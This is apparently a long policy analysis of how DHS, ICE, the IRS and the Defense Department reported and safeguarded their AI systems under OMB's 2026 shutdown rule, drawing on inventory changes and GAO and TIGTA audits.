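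DHS was already narrowing its risk labels under Biden. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) recounts that the department first put 33 percent of its 2024 uses in the high-risk categories, then cut that to 20 percent on review. According to Just Security, DHS had started by presuming that all its immigration AI affected people's rights, then withdrew many of those labels when it applied the principal-basis test. DHS put 39 uses in the high-risk categories in December 2024, when it had 158 active uses, and 51 of 205 in January 2026, or about a quarter both times. Vought's looser wording doesn't seem to have shrunk the category at DHS, perhaps because the department already read the test narrowly.

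One of the 46 is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir built for ICE. DHS describes it as generative AI that extracts information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS said it gave ELITE the lower label because the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for any significant decision. That would be a good reason if the tool only put addresses into a standard format.

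Other accounts of ELITE are hard to reconcile with this one. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) cite internal ICE material, first reported by the news site 404 Media, that describes ELITE as a tool that maps potential deportation targets, compiles dossiers on them and scores how likely an address is to be current. They add that, according to later reporting and officers' sworn testimony, ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. An officer who picks a neighborhood from its map has based that choice largely on ELITE, even after checking each name before an arrest.

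DHS's entry could still be accurate. OMB's rule covers only AI, and ELITE may use AI to extract the addresses and ordinary software to draw the map. If so, the rule would not cover the map, which is the part of ELITE that matters most to the people shown on it. DHS's defense also depends on officers who review and validate the leads, and *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that some of the people with access had not yet passed background checks. It also reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of ELITE. Because of ELITE's label, the April deadline did not apply to it.

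DHS uses similar reasoning for its Autonomous Surveillance Towers, which scan the border and alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) makes two objections. The first is that people cannot unsee an AI's output, so it always shapes what they do next. This is too broad, since it applies equally to any search engine. The second, narrower objection is much better, because agents can't watch the whole border themselves and the alerts therefore determine where they go. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but Just Security had already made nearly the same point about a system of this kind listed in the 2024 inventory.

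A public list can also leave systems out. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) describes records indicating that ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when DHS's public inventory listed 23. DHS published a much fuller list that December, so the gap may have narrowed.

### What changed by July

| System | January 2026 | July 2026 | Reason given for the change |
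|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify (ICE's entry) | Deployed, high-impact, all safeguards in progress | Deployed, high-impact, monitoring in place | – |
| ELITE | Determined not high-impact | The same | – |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | High-impact, safeguards in progress | Pilot, safeguard fields empty | None |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact, safeguard fields filled in | Determined not high-impact, fields empty | None |
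| Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact | Determined not high-impact | Works as a search function |
| Answer Engine | Lower label | High-impact, live since 11 June | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | Pre-deployment | Deployed since June 2025 | None reported |
| AskTSA | Deployed | No entry | None |
| Hurricane Score | Deployed, high-impact, no safeguard unfinished | Retired | None reported |
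| AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool | Deployed, high-impact, safeguards in progress | Retired | None reported |
| FLIR 280 HD | High-impact pilot | Retired | None reported |

DHS deserves some credit for the July list. OMB requires only one inventory a year, and DHS had also updated its list in summer 2025. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that other agencies could learn from these extra updates, because a lot happens in a year and the public should hear about it sooner. DHS also generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses.

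### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify lets an ICE agent use a phone to photograph someone's face or capture their fingerprints. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose matching systems return possible identities. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that federal agents have used the app across the country, on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

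ICE had been using the Mobile Fortify app since 20 May 2025. In DHS's January entry, *Mobile Fortify*, ICE answered "in progress" to all eight questions about safeguards, including testing before deployment. It also had not listed the app's potential harms, because it planned to identify them in the unfinished impact assessment. All of this was still allowed in January.

In the update, dated 12 June, ICE still lists the app as deployed and high-impact. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that ICE now answers the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". ICE gives no monitoring results or performance rate. It probably changed its other seven answers too, since DHS filled in most of these sections, but press accounts of the update quote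 only the monitoring answer.

Even if every answer were "yes," there would still be a problem with the testing. ICE says it did not train, test or evaluate the models behind the app, because CBP owns them. ICE could reasonably rely on CBP's tests of the matching software, but Vought's memo calls for testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Someone therefore has to test the app as ICE agents use it, because a phone photo of a person on a dark street is harder to match than a portrait taken at a passport desk.

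The entry also doesn't show when ICE finished the monitoring protocols. If ICE finished in March, the deadline may have worked as OMB intended, by pushing an agency to add safeguards to a tool already in use. If it finished in late May, it should have turned the matching function off for several weeks unless it had a waiver. The operational date, still listed as 20 May 2025, wouldn't show a pause because it records only when use began.

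### The license plate tool's return to pilot status

ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool became operational in September 2025. In July ICE listed it as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". A pilot may leave those fields blank, but it is less clear whether the tool qualifies for the pilot exemption.

By 12 June the tool had been operating for about nine months. FedScoop's account of the new entry mentions no end date, cap on users or certificate from the Chief AI Officer. A driver passing a camera probably can't opt out, so the opt-out condition may require little here.

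The last condition is that the agency apply the minimum practices where practicable. ICE had reported in January that it was working on all of them, which suggests that it thought at least some were practicable. If so, it should have continued that work during the pilot, but the fields that would show whether it did are empty. Also, a tool already in operation is not a "proposed" use case.

On the public evidence, the tool does not meet the conditions, though DHS may hold records that would change this conclusion. ICE might have withdrawn the tool from most of its offices in April and kept a small trial going while it finished the safeguards. That would be a partial shutdown and a sensible response to the deadline. But if ICE changed only the label, then agents kept using the tool as before while the agency stopped reporting on its safeguards.

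### Labels that DHS lowered and raised

CBP removed the high-impact label from Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said this was possibly "the most troubling entry in the set". He told FedScoop that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

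If Bowman is right that CBP had done the work, it didn't need the new label to keep the tool running past April. The label would still spare CBP from monitoring the tool and keeping its impact assessment current. The label might also be a fair correction, for instance if an officer checks every traveler's documents regardless of what the tool finds. Vought's memo requires agencies to publish a summary of the reasons for such a finding, but the inventory has none for this tool.

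DHS did explain its decision to lower the label on the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when they screen visa applications. It wrote that the tool is an advanced search function for applicants' data and that its outputs aren't a principal basis for any decision. Bowman considers a written justification the minimum for any downgrade, and DHS met that standard. The justification itself is less convincing, because the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud. When a search matches an applicant's face to a record under another name, that match could easily be the main reason an officer suspects fraud.

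The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) raised one label, classifying a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact, and described the tool's safeguards. According to FedScoop, the tool went live on 11 June, months after the deadline. An agency may launch a high-impact tool at any time if the safeguards are ready, so the launch date alone isn't a breach. Answer Engine may be the best example on the DHS list of the rule working, since TSA gave a new tool the stricter label and reported on its safeguards within about a day of the launch.

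The weak point is the appeal process, which DHS marked as not applicable. Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling. An appeal seems appropriate for those consequences, even if it can't be resolved before the person misses a flight.

### A tool in use for a year, and one that vanished

In January ICE listed its Real-Time Language Translation Services as pre-deployment, with no start date. In July it listed the tool as deployed since June 2025. ICE had therefore been using the tool for about seven months when it told the public that it wasn't in use. The pre-deployment label also meant that ICE didn't have to answer the safeguard questions in January, so July's answers can't be compared with earlier ones.

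Bowman praised ICE for naming the vendor, the risks and the safeguards in this entry, but added that ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not". DHS has become stricter about this kind of AI. When ICE was developing what appears to be the same tool in 2024, DHS decided that it did not affect people's rights. Just Security criticized that decision, arguing that agents would probably use the tool to explain rights and deadlines to migrants. DHS now lists the tool as high-impact.

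AskTSA, an assistant that sorted customer queries and summarized complaints for TSA staff, had been in use since December 2024. DHS deleted its entry from the inventory without explanation, so the public can't tell from the inventory whether TSA still uses it. If TSA stopped using it, OMB's instructions required an entry marked "retired". TSA might instead have kept the assistant and moved it to the collective list for everyday commercial software.

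### The retirements

The best-known system DHS retired is the Hurricane Score. ICE had used it since February 2019 on people it supervises in the community while their immigration cases proceed. The model, which ICE trained on closed cases, scored each person's risk of absconding from 1 to 5. Officers considered the score when they reviewed how closely to supervise someone. Fortune (2024) reports that the inputs included the number of violations, time in the program and whether the person had a travel document, according to a letter from Eric Hysen, then the Chief AI Officer, to an immigrant rights group.

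Hysen had said this system must comply by December 2024 or shut down, and it did comply. In the January 2026 entry, DHS's *Hurricane Score*, ICE reported no unfinished safeguards. ICE marked testing, the impact assessment, monitoring and training as done, and recorded an independent review by the Chief AI Officer. It considered a fail-safe not applicable and reported that law, operational limitations or governmentwide guidance ruled out appeals. One could dispute those last two answers, but by ICE's own account the score complied nine weeks before the 2026 deadline, so its retirement doesn't look like a shutdown for noncompliance.

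ICE also reported that the score had no Authorization to Operate. The minimum practices don't include this authorization, and the score may have run inside another system that had one. An analysis in Tech Policy Press identifies ICE's Risk Classification Assessment as the program that hosted the score.

A model can have every safeguard documented and still work poorly. Mackler points out that the Hurricane Score factored in how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Someone under strict supervision was more likely to get a high score, which could then justify stricter supervision. The bias tests that Hysen described in 2024 compared demographic groups and might not have caught this. If ICE found such a flaw while monitoring the model and dropped it for that reason, the safeguards would have helped end its use even though none was missing. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings similarly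 suggested to FedScoop that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended, but she called this a guess.

The résumé screener is a better candidate for a tool halted because of the deadline. ICE started using it in January 2026 to review applications and score applicants with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. ICE labeled the tool high-impact, but that month, shortly before the deadline, it was still working on the testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring, according to FedScoop. ICE had retired the tool by July, so the timing roughly fits.

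Only the cause is unknown, and there are plausible explanations other than the mandate. In January NBC News reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool at ICE had sent recruits to offices without training. FedScoop could not tell whether it was the same tool, but such an error would be reason enough to drop it. ICE was also hiring very quickly and may have needed the screener less once hiring slowed. OPM's advice on hiring tools can't have played a part, since it came out in August.

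The screener was also easy to give up. ICE had hired people without it until January and could do so again, whereas agents in the field had relied on Mobile Fortify for a year. If the deadline prompted ICE to retire the screener, ICE gave up a new tool and kept a more heavily used one. Two systems are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if agencies enforce the rule where it disrupts their work least.

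The other two retirements were probably not shutdowns for noncompliance. One system, FLIR 280 HD, helped the Coast Guard detect people in distress in the water. DHS listed it as a pilot in January, although it had been operational since September 2024, and a genuine pilot would have been exempt. The other, a CBP tool for developing source code, was not high-impact, and DHS had listed it as pre-deployment.

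DHS had also shut down a handful of AI programs by the end of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. They included Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for signs of fraud in asylum applications, and a model that predicted approvals of Form I-539. The timing fits the first deadline, in December 2024, but doesn't prove that the deadline caused the shutdowns. It's also uncertain whether Asylum Text Analytics stayed off, because Mackler, who draws on government records released in litigation, still described it in the present tense in August 2026.

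### The gap between April and July

Anex-Ries told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions about what was happening between April and July" to high-impact uses that had previously shown no information about their safeguards. If a system was listed with unfinished safeguards in January and finished ones in the update, those two entries could fit any of four histories. DHS may have completed the work before 3 April and published it late, switched the system off until the work was done, granted a waiver, or kept the system running in breach of the rule.

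A late update is weak evidence that the safeguards were late. The partial government shutdown that spring may well have delayed the paperwork, and DHS did not post a list dated 12 June until July. GAO found the required information in the January list but did not assess whether individual systems worked. According to EconoTimes's summary of their analysis, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue that the inventory still gives the public too little detail to judge the risks of particular systems.

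A waiver should have left a published summary, but FedScoop's account of the July list mentions none. The new directive that gave DHS's Chief AI Officer broad waiver power took effect in September, so that power can't explain anything that happened in the spring. Bowman objects that the power comes with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiration date. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with governmentwide policy, according to FedScoop, so OMB's narrow grounds for waiving a safeguard should still apply. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects a capable officer to find a way around that condition. The department's own additional rules, such as its ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, look easier to waive.

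DHS could settle the question for most systems by publishing the dates of its impact assessments and the dates it retired each tool. For Mobile Fortify, CBP may already have the records to answer it. The app sends every image to CBP for matching, so CBP should be able to count ICE agents' searches in each week after 3 April.

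## What the Government Accountability Office has audited

GAO has audited agencies' AI inventories, their plans and their oversight offices. None of its published AI audits appears to test whether an agency switched off a system that lacked a safeguard. GAO came closest in December 2023, before OMB's shutdown rule existed, when it checked whether agencies had a plan to fix or retire AI that violated Trump's 2020 order. By July 2025 agencies had carried out four of that audit's 35 recommendations, and none of the four dealt with an AI system in use.

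| Review | What GAO checked | What became of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, 23 civilian agencies | Whether inventories were complete and required plans existed | 4 of 35 implemented by July 2025 |
| February 2024, Homeland Security's cybersecurity AI | Whether the department managed this AI responsibly and listed it correctly | The one on verifying inventory entries is implemented |
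| February 2026, Homeland Security's January inventory | Whether the required information was there | Probably a follow-up to one of the 35 |
| March 2026, Internal Revenue Service | Inventory, staff skills and management of AI | Agency agreed to all eight |
| March 2026, OMB's AI guidance | Whether it covers privacy risks | Two, with no comment from OMB |
| October 2026, Defense Department | The department's Responsible AI program | Department agreed to both |

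### The 2023 audit and its fix-or-retire plans

For the 2023 audit, GAO checked large civilian agencies' AI inventories against federal guidance on what to include. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses of AI, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two listed software that the agencies later decided was not AI. Some left out the stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether there was a system in operation that could be shut down.

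Ten agencies also had not completed the plan to fix or retire AI. Eight of them, including Commerce, Homeland Security (DHS) and Health and Human Services, still had to develop one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA had plans that still needed work and approval. GAO recommended that these agencies produce or finish the plan, so an agency could satisfy the recommendation without retiring any AI.

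As of July 2025, GAO counted four recommendations as implemented, the same four it had closed by mid-2024. Two concerned programs for rotating federal staff between jobs, and a third concerned the Transportation Department's plans for regulating AI outside government. The fourth asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI policy, and GAO closed it because Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, contained one.

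Five agencies had given GAO dates for finishing their fix-or-retire work, the latest of which was 31 January 2025. Interior had been the most specific, promising a process that would cover retiring noncompliant applications. In July 2025, GAO did not count any of the five as done. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter sent to DHS that month, still lists the fix-or-retire plan and two other AI recommendations as open.

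An open recommendation is weak evidence that an agency did nothing. DHS's 2024 review of its deployed high-risk systems under OMB's newer rule served much of the purpose of a fix-or-retire plan, so the department may have seen little point in also writing a plan under the older order.

A closed recommendation is better evidence than an agency's own statement, because GAO asks for documents. EPA told GAO that it had put a new governance plan into effect and updated its inventory, but it supplied neither the documentation nor the inventory, and GAO left both recommendations open. The agencies that told FedScoop in April 2026 that they had stopped noncompliant AI did not have to supply documents.

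GAO made one recommendation to Veterans Affairs (VA) in its 2023 audit, to put all the required information in its AI inventory. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) lists it as still open on 22 January 2026, one of 38 that needed the attention of the department's chief information officer. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, had warned a House subcommittee that without an accurate inventory, VA's oversight of AI could rest on faulty data. The inventory had grown from 40 uses in 2023 to 229 in 2024. The version VA posted in April 2026, with its safeguard questions answered, may have since satisfied GAO.

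### Filled-in fields and finished safeguards

In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. If this was the follow-up to the 2023 recommendation on DHS's list, the department took a little over two years to meet that recommendation.

An agency can supply all the required information about a system that has none of the required safeguards. ICE's January entry for its face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, was complete, although every safeguard was still "in progress". To check the safeguards themselves, an auditor would have to get the impact assessment and the test results, see who signed them and when, and judge whether the tests reflected real use.

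A search for missing information would also not catch a wrong answer, such as the pre-deployment label on ICE's translation tool.

Checking for complete entries is still useful, because an agency that lists a deployed system's impact assessment as "in progress" after the deadline has recorded that the assessment is unfinished. An agency that leaves the field blank can instead say that nobody finished the form.

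Two other GAO audits found errors in agencies' AI inventories. In February 2024 GAO reported that DHS had not verified whether the uses in its AI inventory were correctly described, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not AI. DHS has since carried out the recommendation to verify its entries. In March 2026 GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left AI uses off its inventory and entered poor-quality information about some others. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations, and GAO expected its progress letter in fall 2026.

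Omitted uses are the more serious problem, because outsiders don't know to ask about their safeguards. In the most extreme case, the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's report on another GAO review.

### OMB's guidance as a standard for auditors

Auditors need a written standard to measure agencies against, and for federal AI, OMB writes most of it. For its March 2026 privacy report, GAO assembled a panel of experts, compiled a list of privacy risks and challenges, and compared OMB's guidance with ten of the challenges. OMB had fully addressed only two.

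ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* describes GAO's call for stronger policies on auditing and transparency, which is the part that bears on shutdowns. ICE now reports that Mobile Fortify has "sufficient monitoring protocols". Unless OMB specifies what is sufficient for an app that handles faces and fingerprints, an auditor can confirm that ICE has a protocol but has little basis for calling it inadequate, which also makes it hard to call the system noncompliant.

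GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by updating its guidance or helping agencies share more information. OMB could do so when it updates its AI memorandum, which the AI in Government Act requires by 3 April 2027.

OMB did not comment on the privacy report. It had also declined to meet GAO's auditors for their September 2025 review of federal AI requirements and did not respond to a draft they sent. This especially limits what GAO can learn about the shutdown rule, because extension requests and waiver reports both went to OMB. OMB therefore probably has the only governmentwide record of who asked to keep a noncompliant system running.

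### The Defense Department

GAO noted in a report on generative AI that the Defense Department is exempt from the inventory requirement. GAO's October 2026 review is therefore one of the few public sources on how much AI the department has. Defense officials told the auditors that the department had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, slightly more than VA listed in its first 2025 inventory.

OMB's shutdown rule applies to only some of these, because it excludes national security systems. Federal information security law counts a system as one if it involves intelligence, national security cryptology, or the command of military forces, or if it is an integral part of a weapon. The category also includes classified systems and those critical to a military or intelligence mission. But routine administrative software, such as for payroll, logistics or personnel management, does not qualify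 merely by being critical to a mission.

The rule almost certainly doesn't cover Maven, which picks out objects in imagery and video for military commands, or target recognition software built into a weapon. It probably does cover a program that screens applicants for civilian jobs on an army base, or one that helps a military hospital read scans. The usual principal-basis test applies to both programs. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are exempt from the safeguards even for everyday uses like these.

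The total of 378 doesn't distinguish between systems on either side of that line. GAO was instead examining the department's Responsible AI program, which is meant to put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. The office that runs the program had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

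The council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they ran into problems in those months that working together would have helped with. Vought issued his new memorandum during the gap, and OMB's first shutdown deadline probably fell within it too. The lapse does not prove that the department broke OMB's rule, because the council was set up for a different purpose.

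GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't represent all 378, and a respondent may not have known the monitoring plans. Still, ongoing monitoring is also one of OMB's minimum practices, so if OMB's rule covers any of those three systems, someone has to know before the department uses it whether its outputs will be monitored.

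The department agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, which were to define the council's roles and meeting schedule and to address the staffing shortage. It will have to carry them out under a January 2026 strategy that prioritizes speed. The strategy calls for an "AI first" force and for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO cannot order the department to carry out recommendations, but it also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier ones on similar AI issues.

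### Why nobody has tested a shutdown

Timing explains part of the gap. One GAO audit found that agencies had carried out the 13 requirements it checked from Biden's AI order, but those were due by March 2024, more than eight months before the first shutdown deadline.

GAO's next governmentwide review ran from November 2024 to September 2025. During that time the first deadline passed, OMB paused the rule, and Vought replaced it, so GAO had a better opportunity to ask what happened to noncompliant systems that had no extension. But GAO had set out to describe the requirements, and it listed 94 of them without testing whether agencies complied. Its summary of what agencies must do includes inventories, strategies and contracts, but not the duty to stop noncompliant AI, unless that comes under a general item about following standards.

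GAO's audits can also take longer than the rules last. Young's memorandum was in force for about a year, while GAO's recent audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) handled data took 18 months. An 18-month audit of compliance with the second deadline, started on the day the deadline passed, would end in October 2027, six months after OMB's next memorandum is due.

GAO could test this fairly simply by taking every system that an agency listed as deployed and high-impact in early 2026 and asking for the signed impact assessment. If the signature was missing or dated after 3 April, GAO would ask for the waiver. If there was no waiver, it would check the usage logs for the following weeks to see whether the agency had stopped using the system. The four VA systems that changed stage around the deadline would be a good place to start. GAO could also judge the quality of the safeguards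 using its 2021 framework for auditing AI systems, which includes questions and procedures for each practice.

Getting the records could be harder. In the DOGE audit, four agencies gave GAO incomplete information, and VA and the Small Business Administration did not engage with GAO, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. VA's refusal is the most worrying for an audit of the shutdown rule, because VA has nearly half of the government's high-impact AI uses.

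VA might cooperate more on its hospital software than it did on DOGE, a far more contentious subject. Its officials talked to GAO about generative AI for a report published in July 2025, and they openly named federal AI policy itself as a possible obstacle. The head of GAO can also sue an agency for records, but a lawsuit would delay the audit further.

### What GAO can achieve without the power to compel

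Across all subjects, agencies have implemented 77 percent of GAO's recommendations after five years, and DHS has implemented 86 percent, according to GAO. Agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations from the 2023 AI audit when GAO counted them after 19 months, but those recommendations don't reach the five-year mark until December 2028.

Some of the duties behind those recommendations may not last that long. The inventory mandate from Congress ends in early 2028, and the requirement for fix-or-retire plans comes from an executive order that OMB's memoranda have largely overtaken. If an agency does nothing, the recommendation may eventually no longer apply. GAO closes recommendations that are no longer valid, including two of its highest-priority ones for DHS in the year before its 2026 letter to the department.

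The 77 percent also includes many easy fixes. GAO gives priority status to the recommendations it thinks would do the most good, and VA implemented two of its 29 in the year to May 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). In its letters to VA and DHS, GAO had not given that status to VA's AI recommendation or to DHS's three. GAO's other recent AI work has also led to fairly mild requests. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), for example, asks agencies to collect and apply lessons from buying AI.

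GAO's lack of power to compel agencies matters less for the shutdown rule, though, because Vought's memorandum already orders them to stop using noncompliant systems. The public record lacks an independent account of what agencies did with particular systems, and GAO could supply one if it got the files. If it found, for example, that a named system had run for ten weeks without an impact assessment or a waiver, a congressional committee could call in the official who accepted the risk, and the agency would have a strong reason to turn the system off before the hearing. A committee can request such an audit, and the head of GAO can start one without a request.

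## What inspectors general found inside agencies

Inspectors general can read the files behind an inventory entry and question the people who run the system. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) did this at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2026. In response to the audit, the IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI "as of November 2026", about seven months after OMB's deadline. This is probably the clearest published sign that an agency kept high-impact systems running without a required safeguard. FedScoop's account of the audit does not mention anyone proposing to switch those systems off in the meantime.

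### Five files at the tax service

TIGTA issued the audit, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The audit started from Vought's memorandum.

IRS program managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI. But *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing how staff carried out the testing. The other four had no testing documentation.

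TIGTA warned that without written procedures for checking data, high-impact AI could produce inaccurate or biased results and cause large financial losses. Suppose a model learns which returns to audit from past audits, and those audits fell mostly on one kind of small business. It may keep selecting those businesses, whether or not their owners cheat more than anyone else.

Five cases are too few to support an estimate for the whole IRS, and "80 percent" makes the finding sound more precise than it is. But the audit helps interpret blank safeguard fields in the inventories, which can mean that an agency did the work but didn't finish the form. The IRS auditors also checked for the underlying records, and in four of the five cases those were missing too.

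The staff may have done the checks without documenting them. That would be better than skipping them, but nobody else could repeat the checks or find mistakes in them. Undocumented checks also don't meet the rule, because Vought gave agencies a year to document the minimum practices, and the impact assessment has to cover the system's data.

The unit responsible is Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics. Its managers acknowledged to TIGTA that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but TIGTA found that they "did not prioritize" it. The same unit compiles the IRS's AI inventory and reports to the chief data and analytics officer. The IRS policy on AI governance makes the agency's senior AI leadership responsible for both promoting AI across the agency and overseeing compliance, the same two duties that the Chief AI Officer has one level up.

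### What the IRS promised

TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt a standard process for assessing data quality and document the results. The IRS agreed and said it had already done so.

TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's risk management requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS also agreed to this, giving the November date in its reply. It described the high-impact uses as "currently deployed", so they were not pilots or projects in development. After 3 April, each system without a finished assessment therefore needed a waiver or had to stop.

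Waivers are possible but unlikely. An official who had excused a system from its impact assessment would have had little reason to promise the assessment two months later, and Bracken mentions no waiver. The IRS may instead have had drafts. TIGTA compared the documentation in the agency's impact assessments, so at least some of them existed, perhaps lacking only a section or a signature. An unfinished assessment still breaks the rule, though it is less worrying than none.

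In a strict sense, TIGTA did recommend a stop, since OMB's requirements include discontinuing AI that doesn't comply. But the IRS responded with a date for finishing the documents, and both sides seem to have treated the missing assessments as overdue work. This may have been sensible, because without a model used to pick returns for audit, for example, the IRS would have to use other methods, which could be less accurate or less fair. But an agency is supposed to make that argument in a waiver.

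### Hundreds of uses, 61 of them public

*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS uses AI in hundreds of ways and in some cases has not yet assessed the risks. FedScoop reported that the Treasury Department's public inventory for 2025 lists only 61 IRS uses, up from 49 a year earlier. At least 16 of the 61 involve information technology, and Treasury labeled just one of those 16 high-impact.

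Part of the difference may be harmless. An internal count can include everyday office software that OMB lets agencies list collectively, and the IRS may have added many uses since it compiled the public list. But GAO had found in March 2026 that the IRS inventory was missing some uses. The problem dates back to at least 2024, when TIGTA evaluated the agency's AI governance and received differing lists of its AI projects.

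The requirement to shut down noncompliant AI applies only to high-impact systems, and someone has to assess a system to determine whether it is high-impact. An unassessed system doesn't count as noncompliant, so it stays in use.

Staff cuts may be one reason for the backlog. In its March audit, GAO found that the cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools, and that the agency had no workforce plan for identifying the skills it needed. People with those skills would also test models and write their assessments.

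### Earlier audits of IRS systems in use

TIGTA has come closer to recommending a shutdown over data leaks than over missing safeguards. *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) recommended that the IRS use its traffic logs to identify which outside generative AI sites employees were visiting, then block further access to keep employees from revealing confidential information. The recommendation rested on Treasury's preliminary guidance, not on OMB's safeguards, and it applied to employees' access to outside products, so the IRS did not have to take any of its own systems offline.

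The other recommendation in that evaluation was to speed up work on the IRS's new AI governance structure. IRS managers agreed to both recommendations in November 2024, less than three weeks before OMB's first deadline. A year later, TIGTA's entry on the federal oversight website still listed both as open. A recommendation can stay listed as open after an agency has acted on it, but the 2026 audit suggests that governance was still unfinished.

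In a May 2025 audit of the AI that the IRS uses to choose which tax returns to examine, TIGTA found that a high percentage of examinations ended with no change to the tax owed, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog. A high rate suggests that the selection models may be choosing poorly, though not every such examination is a mistake, because a return can look suspicious and turn out to be correct. Either way, the taxpayer goes through an examination that collects no additional tax.

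TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* recommended that the IRS use examination results in monitoring and refining these models, including classification models it had already deployed. The IRS was to improve the models while they stayed in use. The oversight website lists the recommendations as open. In May 2025 the IRS could lawfully run a high-impact model without ongoing monitoring, because Vought's deadline was 3 April 2026. After that date, a lack of ongoing monitoring would have been a reason to stop using any of these models that counts as high-impact.

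TIGTA found another weakness in monitoring when it examined the IRS's chat services for people who owe tax. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that the auditors told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its chat applications. This recommendation also assumes that the tools stay on. Without such a measure, an agency can't easily tell when a chatbot performs badly enough to suspend, although a chatbot that only answers routine questions may well fall outside the high-impact category.

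The same audit covered live chat, in which taxpayers write to an IRS employee. MeriTalk reports that the IRS held 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024 and classified 290,181 (46 percent) as resolved, although TIGTA cautioned that poor data made the exact rate uncertain. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that managers considered live chat a pilot until June 2025. OMB's AI rules probably don't apply to a service staffed by people, but the case shows that an agency can sincerely consider a service a pilot even after hundreds of thousands of chats. The same could happen under the pilot exemption in Vought's memo, which requires a pilot to be limited in scale and duration but sets no maximum for either.

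### The Small Business Administration's zero

The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, so it formally had nothing to do by the April deadline. Two audits in 2026 give reasons to doubt that it had none.

GAO's audit, published in May, examined why the SBA had taken so long to publish an inventory. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that SBA officials said they had believed they had no AI uses to report from 2021 to 2023. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, which they blamed on missing documentation and staff turnover. That year Senator Joni Ernst wrote to ask why the SBA had not reported certain uses, since it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect loan fraud and screen pandemic relief applications.

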